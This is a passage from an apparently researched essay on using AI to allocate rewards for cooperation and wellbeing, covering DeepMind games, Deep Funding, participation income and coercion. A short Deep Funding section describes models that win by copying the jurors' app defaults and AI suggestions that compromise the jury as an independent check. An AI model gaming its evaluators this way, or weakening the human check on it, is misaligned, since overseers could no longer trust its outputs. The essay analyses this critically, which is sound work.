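where a and b are the player's total payouts under A and B, each divided by the number of coins the player received per round. An extra coin raises this figure by 0.5 for someone who receives 2 coins a round, but by only 0.1 for someone who receives 10. The cheapest way to win votes is therefore to favour the poorer players, up to the point where the richest stops contributing. Real people may vote less selfishly than this. According to *Fair Like Us?* (2026), which compares how people and language models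 judge fairness, earlier experiments found that people's views of their own share were not purely self-interested.

The AI arrived at a stricter version of the last rule in the table. It paid people according to the fraction of their coins they gave, but those who gave less than about half got almost nothing. Under this rule, the player who gave 1 of his 4 coins would lose most of his 2.0. New players then compared the AI's rule with its rivals:

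| Rival | Votes cast | Share for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 776 | 66.2% |
| In proportion to the coins given | 740 | 60.8% |
| In proportion to the fraction given | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| A second AI, trained on purely self-interested players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

The AI's rule had its closest contest with the rule it most resembled. Its advantage over that rival was greatest when everyone had the same number of coins, with 64.5 percent of the votes. In the most unequal games it won 47.4 percent, which is too close to half to show which rule voters preferred.

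The second AI did badly because it had practised on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. In unequal games with real people, it paid mainly the three poorer players. The richest player soon stopped contributing, which left the whole group with less. An allocator for Ines's council could make a similar mistake if its designers assumed that residents visit only for money.

The human referees were 61 former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They could remember what people had done in earlier rounds, which the AI could not. But they were reluctant to give the richest player a low payout, and they gave the poorer players too little credit for contributing most of what they had. They had also practised far less than the AI, so more experienced referees might have done better.

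The council could borrow the AI's idea by paying more for an hour from someone with little free time. This would be fairer than the points in Yang's village, which favoured people who could afford to donate a television. But the AI knew how many coins each player had, while the council would have to ask residents about their free time, and they would have a reason to understate it. In the same way, a player who gave 2 of her 10 coins would seem to have given everything if she could pass as someone with only 2.

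### A shared pool that players could empty

In a later game, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues trained an AI to maximise players' total earnings (*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, 2025; first posted in 2024). A pool starts at its maximum of 200 flowers. Each round, a manager hands out some of them to four players, who keep some as earnings and return the rest. The number of returned flowers grows by 40 percent before they go back into the pool. The game ends early if the pool runs out.

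If the manager hands out all 200 flowers, the players must return about 143 to refill the pool, since 143 × 1.4 is about 200. They can keep the other 57 every round, or almost 2,300 over 40 rounds. If they all keep everything in the first round, they earn only 200 in total. But each player can earn more in the short run by returning nothing and relying on the others.

The researchers again trained the AI on simulated players, then tested it and three simple rules on 40 groups each. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone earns the same and approaches 1 when one person earns everything.

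| How the manager divided the flowers | Games that lasted all 40 rounds | Players still active in those games | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 5% | All four | About 0.1 |
| Half equally, half by the amount returned | 30% | All four | About 0.1 |
| By the amount each player last returned | 60% | Never all four | Just under 0.4 |
| By the AI's rule | 65% | All four in more than half | Just over 0.2 |

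Players under the AI earned about 150 percent more in total than players under the best simple rule, which divided the flowers according to how much each player returned. Inequality was low under equal division, but the pool usually collapsed and left everyone with little.

If flowers are divided in proportion to the amount each person returned, someone who returns nothing gets nothing in the next round, so they have nothing to return and are permanently excluded. The AI also withheld flowers from people who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, after which it made them a generous offer. It shared the flowers more equally when the pool was full and favoured people who returned more when the pool was low.

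Giving people a way back into a reward scheme seems sensible. If Ines stopped visiting for a month because she was ill, the council could offer her a good rate to start again. But a short exclusion does much less harm in a game than in real life, where it could leave someone unable to pay the rent.

Koster and colleagues also turned the AI's behaviour into a rule that they could explain to players. If the pool holds R flowers, the manager divides a fraction w of them equally and the rest by the amount each player last returned, with

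w = (R/200)²².

When the pool is full, w is 1 and everyone gets the same amount. At 190 flowers, the manager divides about 32 percent equally, and at 180 about 10 percent. In a new experiment, players earned about as much under this formula as under the AI, and their earnings were more equal. Players later earned more in total under a retrained AI than under the formula, but their earnings were less equal. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) likewise turns an AI's policy into simple rules for players connected in a network, but tests the AI only in simulation.

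Players clearly preferred the formula to the AI, even when the AI made them more money. They found the formula fairer and easier to understand. This may be partly because the researchers explained how the formula worked but told players only that the AI aimed for everyone to make as much money as possible. Still, a council might do better to use AI to find a good rule and then publish a simple version of it than to let the AI decide each payment.

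### Votes, cooperation and welfare

The pool game shows why an allocator should not simply maximise cooperation. If all four players returned every flower, they would be perfectly cooperative but earn nothing. They earn the most when they return about 71 percent. Because the players preferred the formula, an allocator designed to maximise earnings could choose a different rule from one designed to maximise votes.

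*Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (Han, Duong and Perc, 2024) uses a mathematical model to study the difference between cooperation and welfare. Fifty simulated people meet in pairs, choose whether to cooperate, and tend to copy whoever is doing well. Two people who cooperate get 1 each, and two who refuse get nothing. If only one cooperates, that person loses 1 and the other gains 2. The average payoff then equals x, the share of people who cooperate.

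Suppose an institution gives every cooperator a reward worth r, but 30 percent of its spending goes on running the scheme. Each reward costs r/0.7, or about 1.43r, so the group loses 0.43r each time. Welfare per person is therefore

x(1 − 0.43r).

Han and colleagues find that welfare peaks at about 0.24 per person, with a reward of about 1.2 and roughly half of the people cooperating. With a reward of 2, welfare could be no higher than 0.14, even if everyone cooperated. A council that counted only good deeds would choose the larger reward and leave its residents worse off.

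Punishment makes the difference larger. In the model, equally efficient rewards and punishments lead to the same amount of cooperation, but rewards improve welfare under a much wider range of conditions. An AI might still use punishment because it can be cheaper. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review of this kind of research, describes an AI system that could reward or penalise simulated players at a cost. It began by rewarding cooperation, but as cooperation spread and the rewards became expensive, it switched to penalising those who refused. Likewise, once most residents were visiting their neighbours, an allocator with a tight budget might switch to fining the few who weren't.

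Koster and colleagues acknowledge that maximising votes can benefit a majority at a minority's expense. In the investment game, any minority that lost out was likely to be the richer player, but in the council's scheme it could be the people who needed help. Residents who earned money from visits would far outnumber lonely people over 75, and might vote for payments that were easy to earn over payments that helped Mr Holm. Maximising the number of visits could bring him more company than he wanted. Reducing loneliness is the best of the three targets, but the hardest to measure.

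### Whether people accept an AI's decisions

The investment game did not show how people would react if they knew that an AI was dividing the money. In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2022), pairs of people chose whether an algorithm or another person would redistribute money they had earned through luck, effort and talent. More than 60 percent preferred the algorithm, but participants rated its decisions as less fair and less satisfying than those made by people, according to Space Daily.

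*Human Oversight and Aversion to AI Redistributive Decisions* (Paoli, 2025) describes a newer experiment in which either a language model, ChatGPT-4.1, or a human participant could redistribute a bonus that one of two workers had won through better performance or luck. Reviewers in the United States saw the final division and whether the model or a person had made it, but not why the original earnings were unequal. They could pay a small fee to find out and change the division.

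*Human Oversight of AI Redistributive Decisions* (Paoli, 2026) reports that the reviewers were no more likely to overrule the AI than to overrule a person. This suggests that people would not reject a decision about dividing money just because an AI made it. However, the reviewers were judging how the AI had treated other people, and might have felt differently about their own pay. In August 2026, Paoli registered a second experiment in which reviewers know from the start whether the inequality came from performance or luck.

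In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) studied people whose own pay depended on an AI's judgement. They asked 382 players of the video game Minecraft to make an iron pickaxe in each of three ten-minute rounds. A manager watched each attempt and rated the player beginner, intermediate or advanced, for which the player earned 0, 20 or 50 cents respectively. Players then said how fair they found the rating and, before the next attempt, how motivated they felt.

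| Manager | Average pay per round | Fairness and motivation, compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 29 cents | – |
| A person advised by the rule-based AI | 26 cents | No clear difference |
| An AI based on rules that people had defined | 18 cents | No clear difference |
| An AI trained on people's ratings of gameplay videos | 11 cents | Both lower |

The human managers rated 46 percent of attempts as advanced, compared with 1 percent for the rule-based AI. Players who got a lower rating than they expected tended to find it unfair, but less so when the rating came from the rule-based AI. Dong and colleagues suggest that people take a low rating less personally when it comes from a machine. They warn that employers could use this to cut pay without provoking protest.

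A lack of complaints would therefore be poor evidence to Ines's council that the model was fair. If it set a payment of €8 for visits that a person would have valued at €12, residents might accept this and keep visiting. They might also object eventually, since the harshest AI in the experiment did reduce motivation. The Minecraft players were mostly young men who could not talk to each other, while Ines and her neighbours could easily compare payments.

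### What a game of under an hour leaves out

None of these experiments measured whether people became less generous once the payments stopped. The DeepMind researchers could have tested this by adding some rounds without a referee at the end and comparing them with the same rounds in groups that had never had one. In the games they ran, people might have contributed a lot out of generosity or because they expected to get more back, so the results provide little evidence about crowding out.

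Players also could not fake a contribution, because the software counted every coin, but they could still have behaved strategically. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that rules learned this way may fail when people try to exploit them, and that people who know an AI will learn from their behaviour may try to influence what it learns. For example, Ines's neighbours could refuse to visit anyone during a trial period so that the council would offer higher payments later. In one simulated economy, artificial taxpayers learned to move income between tax years to pay less tax.

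The DeepMind sessions took between 15 and 35 minutes, and the Minecraft experiment took about 40. The longest test in the pool game was three games in a row. From the first game to the third, total earnings grew under the AI and fell under the rule that divided flowers according to the amount returned. This is encouraging, but the three games took place in one sitting, and a council scheme might run for years.

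Finally, the players only decided what to do with money the researchers had given them, so the experiments did not test whether an allocator could change how people treat their neighbours, or whether paying for one kind of help would reduce another. Scoring people could also affect how they treat each other. *Social credit scores reduce interpersonal cooperation and trust* found this in online experiments where participants could see such scores.

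### Deep Funding's models and jurors

Outside the laboratory, AI models already help divide money among open-source software projects that support Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. The scheme, Deep Funding, pays for useful shared work rather than everyday good deeds, but it faces a similar problem because there are too many projects for people to judge. In *distilled human judgment reifying ai alignment*, an employee of the Ethereum Foundation compares this to a teacher who has 1,000 assignments but can grade only 100. Human jurors assess a sample of projects, and competing AI models propose how to divide the money among all of them.

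The organisers use the jurors' judgements to choose between the models. Gitcoin's *deep funding visual guide* describes a pilot that set aside $170,000 for projects, divided according to the winning models. The pilot also offered $40,000 for the models that best matched the jurors and $40,000 for interesting models with open code. A later round had $350,000 to distribute. According to *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, people who build models trade on their predictions of each project's value, and make or lose money depending on whether their trades move the price towards the jurors' judgements. An expert committee decides which judgements count.

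How well this works depends on the jurors' judgment. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) examined 611 comparisons between pairs of projects by 51 jurors. Agreement was 89 percent for very different projects but only 63 percent for similar ones, where chance would give about 50 percent. Thinking for longer did not improve the decisions. A jury could therefore probably tell the council whether Ines had helped Mr Holm more than someone who never visited, but it would be much less reliable at deciding which of two pleasant visits deserved €12.

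The contest also rewards models for predicting what jurors will say, whether or not the jurors are right. In *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, a model builder called Anas explains that the jurors' app already filled in a suggested share for each project. Anas assumed that most jurors would change only a few of these numbers and therefore used them as the strongest guide to the jury's decisions. This is a legitimate way to win a prediction contest, but the contest then rewards a model for copying the app's suggestions instead of working out which projects are valuable.

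AI can also influence the jurors directly. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, an account of how the organisers collected jurors' judgements, describes an AI model for suggesting such shares to jurors to help them vote. If jurors accept an AI's suggestions and other AI models succeed by predicting the jurors' answers, the jury is no longer an independent check on those models. The organisers could measure the suggestions' influence by hiding them from a random group of jurors and comparing that group's answers with the other jurors' answers.

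## Proposals to pay people for living well

Proposals to pay people for how they live are older than Deep Funding, which uses models to decide how much money a piece of software deserves. One of the most discussed, which doesn't involve AI, is Anthony Atkinson's participation income. In *The Case for a Participation Income* (1996), Atkinson, an Oxford economist who studied poverty, argued for a basic income for people who contribute to society, whether or not they have a job. He wanted fewer people to depend on means-tested benefits, which shrink as a person's other income rises, and he saw the payment as an addition to social insurance. He required a contribution because he doubted that voters would support an unconditional income.

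Two newer proposals are about economies transformed by AI. One would give people credits for improving themselves, and the other would have an AI system pay businesses according to how much good they do their customers.

### Participation income

Under Atkinson's proposal, people would qualify for the income if they had a job, worked for themselves or were available for work. They could also qualify through approved study or voluntary work, or by caring for a child or for an elderly or disabled dependant. People who could not work because of illness, injury or disability would also qualify.

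Everyone who qualifies would get the income whatever else they earn, and doing better would not increase the payment. If Ines has a job, she already qualifies, so her visits to Mr Holm earn her nothing extra. She has no reason to fake warmth, and he needn't wonder whether she came for the money. But she has no financial reason to visit more often.

The difficult cases are people without a job. De Wispelaere and Stirton (2007), in *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income*, compare three ways to write the condition. Suppose that Ines has lost her job and is not looking for another:

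| Rule | Would her visits qualify her? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At least ten hours a week of work, study, volunteering for a charity, or care for a dependent parent, child or spouse | No, because Mr Holm is only a neighbour | Leaves out useful activities and invites sham charities and courses |
| Substantial involvement in a socially valued activity | It depends on the official | Gives officials too much power, and they may disagree |
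| A detailed list of approved activities | Only if someone thought to list them | Too complicated for staff and claimants to follow |

Officials would also have to check what people do. They can confirm employment from payroll records and study from university records, but no comparable record exists of who looks after whom at home. To verify care, they would have to monitor homes or rely on self-reports, which are easy to falsify.

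De Wispelaere and Stirton conclude that a government has three options, none of which would satisfy all supporters of the idea. It could keep the condition broad and barely enforce it, which would amount to an unconditional income. It could count only activities that are easy to verify, which would exclude much care and volunteering and make the scheme resemble *workfare* (benefits that depend on working or preparing for work). Or it could strictly enforce a broad condition, which would be very expensive and constantly interfere in people's lives.

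Strict enforcement can also punish the wrong failings. De Wispelaere and Stirton cite research showing that most penalties in the main American cash programme for poor families were for missing appointments or filling in forms incorrectly, and that some families lost the whole payment.

These checks might exclude very few people. Citizen's Income Trust, which favours an unconditional income, cites calculations by Malcolm Torry that Atkinson's conditions would exclude only 1.2 percent of the British population, or 12 people in every 1,000. If officials wrongly rejected just 2 percent of the other 988, they would turn away about 20 people who qualified, more than the 12 they meant to exclude.

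AI weakens one part of De Wispelaere and Stirton's objection, because a model could compare records and assess evidence of care for much less than an official's salary. But it could assess care at home only if someone recorded what happened there, so the intrusion would remain. It might even get worse, because a government that could never afford to send an inspector to every carer could probably afford an app like the one on Ines's phone.

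*Enabling participation income for an ecosocial state* responds to such concerns by proposing that citizens help write the requirements. Their involvement could get visits to neighbours onto the list of approved activities, and people might resent rules less if they had helped make them. But it would not help anyone find out whether a particular visit took place.

Some supporters also see participation income as a step towards less conditional payments. Social Europe's *Reconfiguring welfare in an eco-social state* recommends it as an immediate reform that might allow a move to basic income later. De Wispelaere and Stirton think it could just as easily lead to stricter conditions. If newspapers reported that people were claiming the money for fake volunteering, a government might tighten the rules until only paid work and training counted.

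### Credits for self-improvement

The second proposal, conditional supplemental income, is for a future in which AI and robots can do practically every job. Everyone would receive a basic income that covered the essentials. Companies, governments or AI systems that controlled production would offer extra credits that people could spend on things that were still scarce, such as antiques, large natural diamonds and holidays near real mountains.

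People could earn credits in several ways:

- taking courses in self-improvement or emotional intelligence
- reducing the number of things that make them angry
- overcoming fears
- spending time with other people without alcohol or drugs
- setting themselves challenges, such as fitness goals or fasting
- learning survival skills or farming
- becoming good at an art, a sport or a science

The idea comes from one person's short online post, which does not suggest amounts or explain how anyone would check these achievements. The post argues that machines can provide food and safety but cannot give people self-esteem, which takes their own effort. In this account, people might start for status or possessions. As they took more responsibility for their emotions, they would feel less need for rare things and increasingly do the work for its own sake.

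This is a prediction of crowding in, and the evidence for it is thin. Payment did seem to make homework more interesting to students in New York's weaker schools, and someone who takes a course for credits may find they enjoy it. But other American health incentives typically stopped working after the payments ended, which we would not expect if people had come to value the activity itself. The more encouraging studies of blood donors and vaccination mostly found that rewards did no lasting harm, which is much weaker than showing that they produced crowding in.

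Paying people to improve also requires a starting point to measure from. Someone who loses their temper every day can earn credits by calming down, while someone who has always been patient cannot. People would therefore have a reason to seem angry or frightened before the scheme began. Users of the Carrot app could similarly lower their future step goals by walking less. Few would bother for 4 cents, but a larger reward, such as a holiday in the mountains, would give people more reason to cheat.

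It would also be hard to tell whether a person has become less angry or has only learned to hide their anger. An AI system that watched people at home could detect more outbursts, but it would be paying them to hide their feelings from it. Course attendance would be easier to verify, but the Chinese study app showed that attendance can be a poor measure of learning.

Scarcity creates another problem. If everyone doubles their credits but there are still only 100 mountain cabins, each cabin will probably cost twice as many credits. People would have to keep improving themselves just to have the same chance of getting one. This could undermine the hope that people would care less about status.

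### Paying businesses for the good they do

The Meaning Alignment Institute, a non-profit research group, wants to change what businesses earn money for. In *Market Intermediaries*, Klingefjord and Edelman (2025) argue that contracts usually base payment on things that are easy to measure, such as hours or subscriptions, because it costs too much to find out whether customers benefited. An AI system could interview customers about what they value, negotiate for thousands of them at once, and pay suppliers according to how well things turned out for the customers.

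Some industries already do something similar. Airlines pay for maintenance according to whether aircraft can fly when they need to, and some health insurers pay according to patients' health. Klingefjord and Edelman think that AI could extend such contracts to benefits that only an interview can reveal. They explain the five parts of their system using car repairs:

1. The assessor finds out what customers want, such as a car that lasts rather than one that looks good. It later checks whether they got it, using interviews or data from the car.
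2. The bundler groups customers with similar needs and finds suitable garages.
3. The contract builder sets a minimum and a maximum price, and the outcome determines what the garage receives.
4. The central mechanism assigns groups of customers to garages, taking account of their bids, confidence and past results.
5. Working capital financing provides loans or insurance, so that garages do not have to wait months for their money.

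An invented example shows why the range of prices matters. One contract pays a garage €200 if the car breaks down within two years and €500 if it doesn't. Another pays €320 if it breaks down and €380 if it doesn't. If a garage's repairs last with probability p, the first contract pays 200 + 300p on average and the second pays 320 + 60p, so the first pays more when p is above one half. Garages therefore have a reason to choose the wider range only if their repairs are more likely than not to last, and the intermediary can learn something about their quality from their bids.

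This works less well when the outcome depends on the customer. One reader of the proposal replied that a gym cannot make its members turn up and train properly. A gym that earned more for healthy members would also prefer to recruit people who were already healthy. The assessor would need to estimate how each member would have fared without the gym, which is much harder than asking how they feel.

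The intermediary also differs from Ines's council in whom it pays. The system would treat Mr Holm as the customer, asking him what sort of company he wanted and paying a visiting service or a lunch club if he got it. Nobody would pay him for becoming less lonely or fine him for staying at home.

That difference is less clear when the service is human company. If Ines worked through the intermediary, her income would depend on how much good she did Mr Holm, much as it does under the council's scheme. Klingefjord and Edelman also hope that people will eventually stop being divided into producers and consumers and will move between taking part and contributing, and that prices and incentives will reflect what people find meaningful. It could then be hard to tell whether someone was being paid for a service or for living well.

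### Bribes and false reports

Klingefjord and Edelman recognise that garages might bribe customers for false reviews. Their main safeguard is to move assessment from suppliers to the intermediary. The intermediaries would be audited non-profits with open assessment methods, and customers could choose between them. These rules do more to keep the intermediary honest than to stop a customer and a garage from colluding to deceive it.

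Pooling customers could make bribery cheaper. In the example above, a false report that the repair lasted is worth €300 to the garage. If 1,000 customers share the cost equally, the lie costs the customer who tells it only 30 cents, so a €20 bribe would leave both the customer and the garage better off. If each customer paid their own bill, they would instead be tempted to report a breakdown that never happened. Data from the car could expose either lie, but no such data exist for checking reports about Mr Holm's loneliness.

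Auditors and customers can check open methods, but so can anyone who wants to manipulate the result. In the Kenyan phone experiment, people's behaviour became harder to interpret once they knew the rule.

In an interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*, Edelman was asked how a system of AI agents acting on people's values would withstand bad faith. He agreed that it would need ways to establish trust, such as people vouching for each other, but said that many other researchers were already working on these, so his institute could concentrate on neglected problems. That division of research is reasonable, but a system that pays people on the basis of interviews cannot operate safely until someone has solved the problem of bad faith.

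### The 200-person trial

The Meaning Alignment Institute raised money for a trial in which an AI system would have $20,000 to spend on 200 people, or $100 each. The researchers planned to start with groups of 12 to 20 and then compare the AI's choices with participants' ordinary spending. They acknowledged that 200 volunteers would not include the people who try to exploit a larger system, so a successful trial might not show that the idea would work at a larger scale.

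In June 2025, Klingefjord and Edelman said the trial would take place that summer and focus on social life. The AI would ask people when they felt fulfilled, match them with events and outings, and pay the organisers. *LLM Market Intermediaries*, a funding proposal, moves the trial to the autumn and adds that organisers would be paid only if participants reported a meaningful and positive experience.

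The proposed comparison is flawed because people in the main group would each get $100 from the researchers, while those in the control group would spend their own money. An evening out may feel better when someone else pays for it, regardless of who chose it. A fairer test would give both groups $100 and let only one of them use the AI. Participants might also give a friendly organiser a good report out of kindness, knowing that a bad one would leave the organiser with nothing.

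By August 2025 the institute was inviting people to test something simpler, an app where users describe what would make a friendship more meaningful and get suggestions for small activities (Klingefjord and Edelman, 2025, *Looking for testers for a Social App*). The contracts were to follow once the app worked well.

Results from the 200-person trial are hard to find, and it is unclear whether the full trial took place. None of the posts listed on the Meaning Alignment Institute's site in April 2026 announced results. Paying suppliers by AI-assessed benefit therefore has support from older contracts in other industries but no published test.

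### Adding up a good life

An intermediary can ask each customer about a particular outcome, but a council that paid residents by a flourishing metric would have to assess their lives as a whole. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) draws on work by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele to list the main areas of flourishing: physical and mental health, life satisfaction, a sense of meaning and purpose, good character, and close relationships.

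A simple metric might ask people to rate each area from 0 to 10 and then add up the ratings. Suppose Ines stops visiting Mr Holm and spends her Sundays at the gym:

| Area | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 6 | 9 |
| Life satisfaction | 7 | 7 |
| Meaning and purpose | 7 | 7 |
| Character and virtue | 7 | 7 |
| Close relationships | 8 | 6 |
| Total | 35 | 36 |

Her total rises, so the council would pay her more for abandoning her neighbour. If relationships counted double, her total would fall from 43 to 42. Whoever chooses the weights therefore decides whether she counts as doing better, and someone who sees only the total cannot tell what she gave up. Neither total includes Mr Holm's loneliness, because the metric covers only her life.

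The council could avoid some of this by reporting the five areas separately, but it would have to combine them to decide how much to pay Ines. It could also no longer trust the ratings, since she could raise her income by giving herself a 10 for everything. People have much less reason to exaggerate in an anonymous survey.

The choice of areas also depends on what one thinks a good life is. Laukkonen and colleagues describe four families of theories, based on pleasure, getting what one wants, a list of things that are good for everyone, and developing virtues and abilities. A difficult afternoon comforting Mr Holm might count as bad under the first and good under the last. They also note that the trade-offs between areas of flourishing differ across cultures, social positions and stages of life. Weights that suit a 25-year-old might therefore suit Mr Holm badly, and changing them for each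 person would make payments hard to compare.

### Thick models of value

Edelman and Klingefjord also co-wrote *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes describing what people value in more detail. It gives the example of a person who wants meaningful connection. A social media company records this as engagement and then as daily active users, and investors see only quarterly revenue. Each measure leaves out more of what the person wanted.

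Edelman and colleagues propose *thick models of value*, which set rules for what can count as a value without choosing anyone's values for them. They compare this to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but leaves them free to say what they like. Such a model should separate values from cravings and passing fashions, represent values that people share, and give guidance in situations nobody foresaw. Recording people's choices isn't enough, because an addict and an enthusiast may choose the same thing. A written instruction such as "be helpful" isn't enough either, because people can interpret it in very different ways.

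One version defines a value as something a person pays attention to when making a choice and cares about as more than a means to something else. An AI interviewer asked people how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl considering an abortion. Some began with a slogan or a verdict but, after reflection, talked about things like whether she had a chance to consult more experienced mentors. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation, and the researchers combined these judgements into a map called a moral graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value had not won.

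An interview like this might reveal that Ines notices when Mr Holm wants to talk and when he would rather sit quietly. That would describe a good visit much better than a count of warm phrases would. But nobody in the experiment earned money by describing their values, and most people have little reason to lie about how a chatbot should behave. If Ines's pay depended on meeting her own description of a good visit, she would have a reason to describe one that was easy to provide.

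The council would also have to turn the description back into a number to decide between €8 and €12, which would lose much of the detail, however good the interview was. The thick description would still be useful for challenging the payment, since Ines could point to what the model had overlooked. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as still mostly theoretical and list resistance to manipulation among the open questions.

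### Guidance that people have asked for

*Positive Alignment*, a paper by a group including researchers from Oxford, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, is about how AI systems in general could help people flourish, not about paying people. But it discusses a problem that any council with a flourishing metric would face. An AI system that promotes wellbeing can become paternalistic if it is built on hidden assumptions about how people should live and steers everyone towards living that way.

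Laukkonen and colleagues propose letting people and communities decide what a system should help them achieve. They distinguish guidance that people have consented to from goals that experts define or enforce on their behalf. They also want many organisations to share oversight, so that no single institution's idea of the good life prevails.

Suppose Ines wants to visit Mr Holm more often but keeps putting it off. She could put €50 into an app and set it to return €10 after each of her next five visits. The app would be paying her to do something good, but she would have chosen the goal and could choose a different one next month. If the council set the same goal and offered her €10 a visit, she might behave the same way without ever having decided that she wanted to visit more often. Her consent would also mean less if she accepted the council's goal because she needed the money for rent.

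Community control would have problems too. A neighbourhood might vote to reward church attendance or early rising, and residents who disagreed would have less say than if they had set their own goals. Some people could realistically move elsewhere, but Mr Holm probably could not.

### What people keep if they refuse

The proposals differ most in how much power they give to the person whose life they are supposed to improve:

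| Proposal | Who sets the goal | Who judges | Who gets the money | What someone who refuses still has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation income | The government | Officials | People who meet the condition | Social insurance and other benefits they qualify for |
| Conditional supplemental income | Companies, governments or AI systems | Unspecified | People who improve themselves | The basic income |
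| Market intermediary | Customers, through interviews | An AI assessor | Suppliers | Their own money and the ordinary market |
| Unconditional income | Each person, for their own life | Nobody judges conduct | Everyone eligible | The full income |

Refusing the self-improvement credits is easy only if the basic income is generous. If the basic income were €1,500 a month and the credits at most €100, someone who refused the courses would be nearly as well off as their neighbours. If it were €500 and the credits up to €1,100, they might have to live on less than a third of what their neighbours received. The proposal doesn't specify the level of the basic income, so we can't tell which case it would resemble.

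Customers can leave a market intermediary more easily, as long as businesses still sell to people outside it. Suppliers may have less choice. If most of Ines's clients came through one intermediary, she would have to accept its assessments or lose much of her income.

An unconditional income avoids most of these problems. Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, would rather give people money than keep trying to predict how they will live and design benefits to match. The government would still have to decide who was eligible and get the money to people without bank accounts, but it would not need to know how people spent their time.

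The best-known objection to an unconditional income is political, and it led Atkinson to propose a condition. The Social Policy Association's *Participation Income Outperforms Basic Income as a Future Social Security Model* argues that an unconditional income gives people no chance to reciprocate, which could weaken support for public benefits. If Torry's figure of 1.2 percent is right, nearly everyone already contributes in one of Atkinson's ways. The main reason to check would then be to reassure voters, and it is doubtful whether that justifies watching carers at home.

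Klingefjord and Edelman object that a basic income would leave people dependent on whoever controls the wealth AI produces, and that companies would still profit from products that are bad for their customers. The first objection applies at least as strongly to conditional payments, because people would depend on the same institutions and would also have to please them. The second is more convincing, since giving people money does not change what businesses try to sell them.

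But an intermediary does not replace an income, because its customers need money to spend. In the planned trial, that money came from research grants. A council could combine the two ideas by giving Mr Holm an unconditional allowance and letting him use an intermediary if he wanted help finding company. The council would have to accept that he might spend the money on something else, such as a better television.

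## Does paying people to flourish reduce their autonomy?

Mr Holm can spend an unconditional allowance on a television because nobody judges how he uses it. Suppose a council instead pays a resident, Mara, a monthly supplement that depends on how well she is living. An AI system scores her flourishing from 0 to 100, using her answers to weekly questions and data from her phone. She receives €5 per point, so her current score of 60 earns her €300.

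Whether the supplement makes Mara less able to live by reasons and values she can endorse on reflection depends on details that vary from scheme to scheme:

| What varies | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Mara's other income, when essentials cost €900 a month | €700 | €1,500 |
| Her goals | The council chooses them | She chooses them and can change them |
| The scoring rule | She can see it | It is hidden from her |
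| The offers she gets | The same as everyone else's | Adapted to what has worked on her |

There are four arguments that the supplement would reduce her autonomy. They apply to different versions of the scheme, and changing the scheme to address one argument can strengthen another.

### An offer Mara cannot afford to refuse

Suppose Mara's other income is only €700. The argument from pressure goes like this:

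1. Without the supplement, Mara cannot pay for essentials, and she has no other acceptable way to get the money.
2. People are not free to refuse a proposal if every alternative is unacceptable.
3. If Mara is not free to refuse, whoever sets the conditions controls part of her life.

Many people who oversee medical research find the second premise intuitive. In a survey cited in Millum and Garnett's *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, 82 percent of the ethics committee members, researchers and others surveyed agreed that payment is coercive if participants feel they have no reasonable alternative to taking part.

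Most philosophers who have written about such payments think they don't coerce people, because they are offers rather than threats. Their usual starting point is Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, threats and offers can have the same structure. "Your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a life-saving drug. Nozick tells them apart by comparing each proposal with a baseline of what would normally happen. Someone who refuses the robber ends up worse off than that baseline, but someone who refuses the drug company does not.

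"Normal" can mean what people expect or what morality requires. In one of Nozick's examples, a slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what the slave expects, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat him. Nozick uses whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which here is the moral one, so he counts the proposal as a threat.

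In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) retells another of Nozick's examples, in which a dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 starts demanding a disagreeable task as well. Nozick counts this as a threat too, because the addict prefers the old arrangement. By the same reasoning, a council would be threatening Mara if it tied a previously unconditional €300 to her score, or if it raised the score required for a payment she already received. If the council had a moral duty to ensure she could afford essentials, making the money conditional would be a threat even if it had never paid her before.

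Zimmerman wants to explain coercion without first deciding what people have a right to. He argues that an offer is coercive only if the person making it actively keeps the other person from a better starting position. Suppose a man is kidnapped and abandoned on an island by a factory owner, who then offers him a terrible job there that will keep him from starving. A second factory owner on the island, who had no part in the kidnapping, makes him the same offer. Zimmerman thinks both owners exploit the man but only the kidnapper coerces him. A council that abolished Mara's unconditional benefit to pay for the scored supplement would resemble the kidnapper, while a charity that later offered her a scored payment would resemble the second owner.

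Mara faces the same choice whoever caused her poverty, so its cause can't explain everything that is wrong with her situation. According to Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that an offer could coerce its recipient even if the person making it had no control over the recipient's circumstances.

Millum and Garnett offer a more useful account for Mara's case. They separate coercion that makes consent invalid from "coercion as subjection", which leaves consent valid but makes a person's life worse in one respect. It requires three things:

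- She acts because this is her only way to avoid something she finds unacceptable.
- Someone else gets her to act by helping to make this her only way out.
- That person has reasons for wanting her to act that do not also motivate her.

Subjection comes in degrees, and other benefits can outweigh it. Under the third condition, it matters who chose the goals. Suppose the council pays Mara to attend yoga classes because it thinks they are good for her, and she goes only to pay the rent. The council would then be making her serve its purposes, even if it means well. If she instead chose yoga to relieve her back pain, and the council pays her for the same reason, most of the subjection disappears.

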